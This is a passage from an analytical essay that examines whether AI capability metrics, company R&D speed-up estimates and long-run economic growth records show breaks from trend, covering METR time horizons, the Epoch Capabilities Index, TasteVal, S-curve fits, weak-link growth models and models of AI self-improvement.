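For three decades, people who checked the formula against the actual population found more people than it predicted. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its final date. On current UN estimates, the population that year was about what the formula predicted.

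But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. Under the formula, the rate should have kept rising, because it equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left. By 1980 it should have reached 2.1% a year, but it was about 1.8%. Someone comparing growth rates could have suspected a break around then, rather than waiting until 2001 for the level to fall 14% below the curve, twice the typical error.

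The early surplus caused much of the delay. Population was above the curve when growth began to slow, so it took years to fall back to the curve and several more to drop clearly below it. A metric that has recently run ahead of its trend can hide a slowdown in the same way.

The margin of error was also misleading, because it assumed that the hyperbola was the right curve. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the model behind the hyperbola as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The loop weakened within a few years of von Foerster's forecast, and slower population growth removed the reason for expecting a hyperbola. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the day the formula reached infinity.

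### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A break would show up even more slowly in economic output than in population. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of average growth over n years is then 2/√n percentage points. A lasting rise to 4% would take four years to reach two standard errors above the old average, and a rise to 3% would take sixteen.

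William Nordhaus looked for signs that might appear earlier. In a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021, he asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, by which he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth driven by computing and AI. He grouped the ways this could happen into those that work through demand and those that work through supply.

On the demand side, the fast-improving part of the economy has to become a larger share of the whole, which rapid progress doesn't guarantee. If the price of computing halves and people buy less than twice as much of it, they spend less on it. Slow-improving services such as haircuts and nursing then take up a larger share of spending and hold back overall growth. Nordhaus found in earlier research that American industries with fast productivity growth tended to take a shrinking share of spending in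 this way.

On the supply side, the result depends on how easily computers and other capital can replace workers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, s. If s is below 1, workers become the bottleneck and extra machines add less and less. If s is above 1, machines can take over more of the work, and growth can keep accelerating as they accumulate. In the standard model,

capital's share of income = a × (capital/output)^(1 − 1/s)

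where a is a constant. Suppose that owners of capital receive 35% of income and that capital grows fourfold relative to output. With s at 1.25, their share rises to 46%. With s at 0.8, it falls to 25%. The direction of change can therefore reveal which kind of economy it is, possibly long before growth takes off.

Nordhaus turned this reasoning into a set of tests. Before a supply-side singularity, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster than output, and information technology should make up more of the capital stock. Productivity and wage growth should also accelerate. In American data, capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

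A rising capital share is weak evidence by itself, since stronger monopolies or weaker trade unions can also raise it. Accelerating productivity would be more convincing, but it takes years to distinguish from an ordinary boom. Nordhaus's data end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only a few years of annual accounts since then could show a change.

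## Has AI progress already departed from its trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both started rising faster in 2024, and some narrower metrics sped up again in late 2025. In early 2026, however, researchers fitted an S-curve in which growth was already slowing.

### The speed-up of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. To estimate the earlier rate, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The acceleration would be only 50% if the earlier rate was really 10 points a year, and 150% if it was 6. Ho and colleagues' 1.95-fold estimate adds little independent support, since the index uses their method.

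Epoch AI also found an acceleration in METR's time horizon, but it was smaller, at 40%, and came in October 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last pace is 2.2 times the first, which suggests a larger change than Epoch AI found, though different starting dates and versions of the data may explain much of the gap.

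In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Removing a third of a doubling from the end would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days, so the correction doesn't explain the speed-up.

### Did the tests change instead?

Critics have another explanation for both bends, which is that newer tests may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. METR's task suite combines a set of short software actions with a set of much longer tasks. As with the 50-step task, a small gain in reliability raises the success rate on long tasks much more than on short ones.

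Suppose steady progress adds 12 percentage points a year while models are working through the short tasks. Each doubling of the horizon takes about 6 points, so the horizon doubles every six months. If the long tasks are twice as sensitive to progress, the same progress adds 24 points a year once models reach them, and the horizon doubles every three months. METR's chart bends after models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short tasks end.

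The ECI is harder to explain this way, because Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for sharper tests. But the correction assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and most of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. An index made from such tests increasingly measures what reasoning models do best, so it could start rising faster when those models arrive even if other abilities improve at the old pace.

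Epoch AI's cross-checks support a real acceleration, but they don't fully answer this objection. On data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four metrics: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found none in the fourth, a single benchmark called WeirdML. For the three metrics that sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

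Only one of the tests in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, so the index has the same weakness as the ECI. WeirdML doesn't have the problem of new tests replacing old ones, and it shows no acceleration, as the critics would expect. However, one noisy benchmark could miss a real change.

The slow progress of non-reasoning models is evidence against the critics' explanation that sharper tests produced the apparent speed-up. These models were scored on many of the same tests, so their progress should have appeared to speed up too. A shift towards testing reasoning could still explain why it didn't. The evidence therefore supports faster progress in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems better than it supports faster progress in AI ability as a whole.

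### The ECI and the time horizon since 2025

The best public models have stayed close to the post-2024 trend line. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 137 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 165 two years later. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, about two months ahead of that line. The uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone spans five points, so a two-point lead isn't evidence of another break.

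In February 2026, time horizons seemed to show a break from the trend. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon should have grown from 6 hours to about 8.5. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with the trend and even with no progress since GPT-5.2. METR's David Rein had warned that when his colleagues call the measurement extremely noisy, they "really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

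Data from more models would normally reduce the noise, but the next models reached the 16-hour limit of METR's original suite. The suite therefore can't show whether the trend continued, sped up or slowed after early 2026.

### A break in research skill

The clearest sign of a later break comes from a narrower test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, which it defines as the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model being tested gets one of eight AI research problems and describes in words which experiments to run. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the first model's programming skill matters little. Each attempt can use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each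 task serves as the baseline.

Their main metric, the compute multiplier, is

expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

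The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and every 3.0 months afterwards. The confidence intervals for these doubling times, 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 after it, don't overlap. Jaffe and Sherburn found the date by running a Chow test at each release date with at least three models on either side and choosing the one with the highest F, 26.5. To account for testing many dates, they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that high.

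They are less sure about the date of the break. When they resampled the tasks and attempts, the search placed it at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. The new slope is more stable, with the typical doubling time after the break staying between 2.5 and 3.0 months across a range of alternative methods.

A second metric from the same experiments, the performance multiplier, shows no clear break. It compares the model's final score with the expert's, ignoring how much computing time each used, and it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its F also peaked at GPT-5.2, at 7.2. With only 17 leading models, a peak that high occurs by chance about 12% of the time, even though it exceeds Andrews's large-sample threshold of 5.9.

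The two metrics can disagree because researchers usually make their easiest gains first. Suppose an expert's score is 50 after 5 hours, 75 after 10, 90 after 20 and 100 after 40. Four successive models each work for 40 hours and finish with scores of 50, 67, 83 and 100, so their final scores rise in nearly equal steps.

| Model | Final score | Expert's time to reach it | Compute multiplier | Growth since the previous model |
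|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 hours | 0.13 | |
| B | 67 | 8 hours | 0.21 | 1.7-fold |
| C | 83 | 16 hours | 0.39 | 1.9-fold |
| D | 100 | 40 hours | 1.00 | 2.6-fold |

The multiplier accelerates although the scores don't, because the expert needs so many hours to gain the last few points. This might explain part of the break. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce the problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then converting the results to the human scale.

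The break is also compatible with ECI staying on trend. Before GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Research taste has therefore been improving 3.4 times as fast per ECI point. That accounts for most of the fall in doubling time from 14.0 months to 3.0, a 4.7-fold acceleration.

It is uncertain how far this extends to real research. Only six of the leading models predate the break, and outsiders can't inspect the eight tasks, which the researchers keep secret so that models can't learn the answers. A labelling model examined 540 of the AI systems' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. Most tuned or combined existing recipes.

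The tasks also provide a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models both roughly halved. Messier problems might therefore lower the curve without changing its slope, but two models and four tasks are too few to establish that.

### The case for levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve better than an exponential. In its simplest form, their model is

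horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1 and γ is the ceiling. They fitted it to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point, after which the horizon gains less each month than the month before, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had placed it far in the future.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the researchers measured these errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curve, and the S-curve has an extra parameter with which to match those points.

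The two curves were also fitted to minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so errors on the newest models dominate. Missing GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the squared error, while missing a three-hour horizon by a tenth adds 324. METR's curve was bound to do worse on a measure it wasn't fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and describe their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

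Their more elaborate model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base ability of language models and the added ability of models trained to reason each follow an S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. Their combined growth can look exponential for years because reasoning rises quickly while base ability levels off. Once reasoning levels off too, overall growth stops unless a new breakthrough adds another curve.

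Later results contradict the simple curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should be no more than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the month the paper appeared. The interval around that estimate starts at 5 hours, so the result alone couldn't rule out a six-hour ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview soon reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, about 16 hours.

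The two-part model did somewhat better. It followed METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it didn't predict an early stop. But starting from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon, METR's original seven-month doubling time gives only about nine hours by then, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded that five months earlier.

Neither failure shows that growth will continue. Ge and colleagues could still be right that each new method eventually runs out. But someone could always explain further growth by adding a third S-curve, so testing the idea requires predicting when the next curve will level off.

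### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as serious. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

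An estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the true value is above or below a threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

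METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, relies largely on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. The baseline period began in March 2024 and falls mostly after the first speed-up, so if the estimate is right, progress in Anthropic's models has accelerated twice.

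The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A company that starts from behind can also speed up without moving the frontier much.

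Including several unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, thezvi writes, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the slope hadn't changed. The unreleased models were stronger, which made that harder to argue. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

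It is harder to establish that AI caused the acceleration than that the acceleration occurred. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose to 1.9 times the baseline, 80% of that increase means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so a test that requires AI alone to double the rate may or may not have been met. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

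Evidence about individual productivity can't settle this either. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, even though the models were improving only about twice as fast. Self-reports are unreliable, and faster staff may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at how much code staff produced instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other METR staff disagree with his conclusion.

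### A slower trend on real work

Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate the pace of AI progress because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He finds in OpenAI's records of its own work that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October 2026 help explain this result. The table applies METR's formula to them, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two task-length ranges.

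| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes. It grew by only about a quarter in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The two horizons moved apart because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks.

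This weakens Naam's case that real work follows a much slower trend, but doesn't refute it. Employers often need AI to succeed far more than half the time, so the 80% horizon matters more to them. But both published success rates are for tasks longer than two hours, so the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated far below the measured range. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimate would rise from 16 minutes to 24. These figures also can't show a break, because two dates determine only one slope.

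Revenue depends less on how researchers design tests. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had grown at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's growth speeds up.

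For example, suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows 10-fold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. An analyst who had fitted a single exponential to the total would report a break, but one who had followed the companies separately would see that neither growth rate had changed.

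### Verdicts by metric

The ratings in the confidence column are judgements based on sample size, how much each result depends on the method, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Metric | Period | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 2021–2026 | Change of slope in 2024, none clear since | High for the scores, moderate for AI ability in general |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2019–2026 | Faster since 2024; unreadable above about 16 hours | Moderate for the speed-up |
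| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 2024–2026 | Probable change of slope in late 2025 | Moderate; much of the evidence is secret |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | 2023–2026 | Change of slope around December 2025 | Moderate for these tasks, low for research in general |
| TasteVal performance multiplier | 2023–2026 | No clear break | Low, because the sample is small |
| OpenAI's success rates on real work | March–October 2026 | Rapid growth at 50% success, slow growth at 80%; too few dates to show a break | Low |
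| Revenue of leading AI companies | 2024–early 2026 | Faster overall growth, largely explained by Anthropic's rising share | Moderate |
| Simple S-curve fitted to time horizons | 2019–2025 | Later models exceeded its ceiling | High |

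## What does past continuity imply about the next step?

AI metrics go back only a few years, so forecasters also look at longer records. One argument for continuity is that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. If electricity and computers didn't change that rate, perhaps AI won't either.

### A century and a half at 2%

At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years and grows about 20-fold in 150. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that people automated work throughout that period, using engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, yet growth did not speed up.

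Computing is the most striking example of rapid technical progress without a break in economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore doubled roughly every two years for half a century, while 2% growth raised income less than threefold. Someone who knew in 1970 how far computers would advance might well have predicted a break in growth.

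But a steady average can hide large temporary effects. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would leave output 16% higher. On a logarithmic chart of 150 years of growth, that gain would be about 5% of the height. The long record is therefore good evidence that no technology since 1870 raised the growth rate permanently, but weaker evidence that none raised it for a decade.

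*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) suggests another explanation for the flat line, which is that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. It argues that American growth since the 1950s relied partly on rising education and rising investment in research, neither of which can increase forever. Suppose growth would have faded from 2% to 1% without new technology. An invention that added one percentage point would have kept growth at 2%, and one that added three would have raised it to 4%. The line alone can't show how much earlier technologies added to growth, so it can't show how much AI will add.

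Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, would have disappeared. This supports the idea that continuous growth needed continuous automation, but the estimate depends on a model and on a list of automated tasks obtained by querying ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

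### Weak links and slow diffusion

Jones and Tonetti expect AI to speed up growth, but slowly, because of what they call weak links. If production needs many different tasks, the tasks that machines can't do will hold back the rest. How much they do so depends on σ, the same kind of elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus used, but between tasks instead of between workers and machines. Suppose AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes and σ is below 1, total output is multiplied by

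(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% more output | 2% more | 8% more |
| 50% | 19% more | 2 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 90% | 78% more | 10 times as much | 10,000 times as much |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would add little to output. The 19% in the table matches Jones's illustrative figure for replacing all cognitive labour, which he treats as half of the economy's inputs. But replacing that labour could make output 16 times as large if tasks were easier to substitute for one another. An economist who is unsure about σ should therefore be very unsure about growth, even if they are confident about AI's abilities.

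The choice of precedent matters as much. Jones and Tonetti ran their model with two sets of historical figures. When AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Both results are extrapolations from the past, so a forecaster who says that AI will follow history still has to specify which part of the economy's history.

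Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, because it predicts earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which machines can do most cognitive work, so past data can't settle this disagreement.

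The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which is slow. Better models can speed up the invention of methods, but firms still have to retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

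Their argument is compatible with a time horizon that doubles every four months, because it concerns how fast the rest of society can change. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model on the day training ends, whereas a hospital may need years to approve and install a new system. If AI research adopts AI fastest, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent AI from speeding up its own development, though it could still limit the funding for that development.

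Economists who study weak links don't rule out a fast transition either. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model modest, substantial and extreme change through 2030, so Jones evidently doesn't regard 2% growth as a law. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

### Does a longer record point the other way?

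A chart that starts in 1870 leaves out the largest known change in economic growth. For most of history, output grew so slowly that nobody could have noticed it within a lifetime. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted a sequence of exponential curves, which he called growth modes, to estimates of world output spanning two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Growth in output before the next mode took over |
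|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson's fitted curve eventually approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, but actual world output has taken about 20 years to double in recent decades. If another mode brought a similar speed-up over the fitted pace, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson considered the pattern weak evidence that such a mode might appear within the next century. The pattern contains only two transitions, so it provides little evidence about when a third would come or how large it would be.

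In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating process with random shocks to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Without the shocks, his model is roughly

growth rate = a × output^0.55

where a is a constant. Every time output grows 3.5-fold, its growth rate doubles. The median date at which the fitted model reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the model leaves out limits such as natural resources.

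Even as an extrapolation, 2047 is hard to reconcile with recent growth. In a model of this form, output reaches infinity in 1/(0.55 × growth rate) years. To get there by 2047, output would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, when Roodman's data end, which is roughly twice the actual rate. With 3% growth, the same formula gives a date around 2080. World output seems to have fallen below its hyperbolic trend, as world population did earlier.

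Hanson's history contains breaks, while Roodman's is one smooth, accelerating trend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that the early data are too poor to tell these histories apart. A widely used series by the economist Michael Kremer shows growth rising in proportion to population for thousands of years, but Garfinkel found that its figures for 10,000 BC through 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth.

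Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's estimates of English productivity fit Garfinkel's account, since they show no growth before about 1600. They cover only one country, but they come from records of wages and prices rather than guesses about prehistory. The long record does show that an economy's growth rate can rise enormously. Whether it will rise again depends on what caused the earlier rises and whether AI could do something similar.

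### When AI helps to build AI

Better steam engines helped to pump out coal mines and so to fuel more steam engines, but engines never designed their successors. AI systems already do part of that work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how fast such a feedback loop could make AI improve. Economists often describe the loop with the equation

rate of improvement = k × A^r

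where A is some measure of AI ability. If r is below 1, ability grows more slowly than an exponential. If r is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If r is above 1, it grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth.

The equation assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. But developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability can't become infinite by that date.

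The table shows four loops that start at an ability of 1, with a first cycle of 12 months.

| What happens in each cycle | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles; cycles stay at 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Ability grows 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold and so on; cycles stay at 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Ability doubles; each cycle is half as long as the last | 2 | infinite | | |
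| Ability doubles; cycles halve in length but never fall below one month | 2 | 32 | 131,072 | about 540 million |

In the second row, ability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. In the last row, growth accelerates until the cycles reach their minimum length, then continues as a very steep exponential.

Ord thinks each round of AI self-improvement is likely to have a minimum duration. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that affects only a small part of its ability. Improving a large training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress will move from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one, then level off as ability nears some limit. The move between the two exponentials would be a change of slope, and a large one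 to someone who had fitted only the human-paced curve.

Rising growth rates don't prove that AI is heading for a singularity, because they can also occur without one, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Feedback that is weak now could strengthen later, and strong feedback could run into a limit. He recommends tracking the generation time as well as the size of each gain.

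### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop. They ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model this happens if

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

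They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5, the number of ECI points that models gain when effective training compute grows 2.7-fold. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Sixteen successive gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about four, which matches what Anthropic's staff reported by spring 2026. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated the effect.

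The comparison is rough because both the threshold and the estimated 9% gain are uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. If the rate is tenfold and research effort is still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would exceed. If it is 2.5-fold, an estimate for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it doesn't show any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. If AI only doubled productivity, the average gain was 4% per point.

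Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. They cite, as one sign of this strengthening, OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent running AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, because AI can speed up a company's research substantially even if the company still needs more staff and computing power to keep accelerating.

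A strong loop could also stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing time, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if AI cut that process's computing time to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, especially in work where a program can quickly check the result. They also warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming as useful in the rest of the economy.

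### What continuity does not rule out

Even if AI continues past trends, it takes further evidence to conclude that its effects will come late, stay small or give plenty of warning. People who argue for continuity often draw these conclusions.

A metric that stays on trend can still reach an important level soon, as the working-month calculation showed. The record of 2% growth in income per person doesn't rule this out, because income doesn't measure what machines can do. An AI system could perform nearly all remote work while income per person was still growing at its usual rate.

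Smooth growth can also have large effects. Growth of 2% a year, the standard example of continuity, made Americans about 20 times richer. Steady improvement in engines eventually removed most horses from American farms. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the change takes all 30 years. Ord adds that AI could make research ten times faster without altering the shape of the curve, and he thinks making ten years of progress every year would already bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

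People have ample warning only if they know which level of a metric matters and have enough time to respond before the metric reaches it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI systems' success rate on tasks of a given length can rise from 10% to about 50% in roughly a year. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to law in force, long enough for nearly ten doublings.

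The underlying process can also change before the metric does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, small improvements add up from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1.

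Economic statistics may give even less warning of harm than of benefits. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay large gains because machines must first take over nearly every task. Weak links may also bring the risks sooner, he argues, because an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system with superhuman programming skills could help a criminal attack the financial system years before it noticeably raised national income.

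### A forecast from three hypotheses

Past data don't determine a single path, so a forecaster can give each possible path a weight and combine them. For example, the forecast could be for the date when the 50% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. That target is definite, though reaching it isn't the same as reaching AGI. It is 7.4 doublings from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

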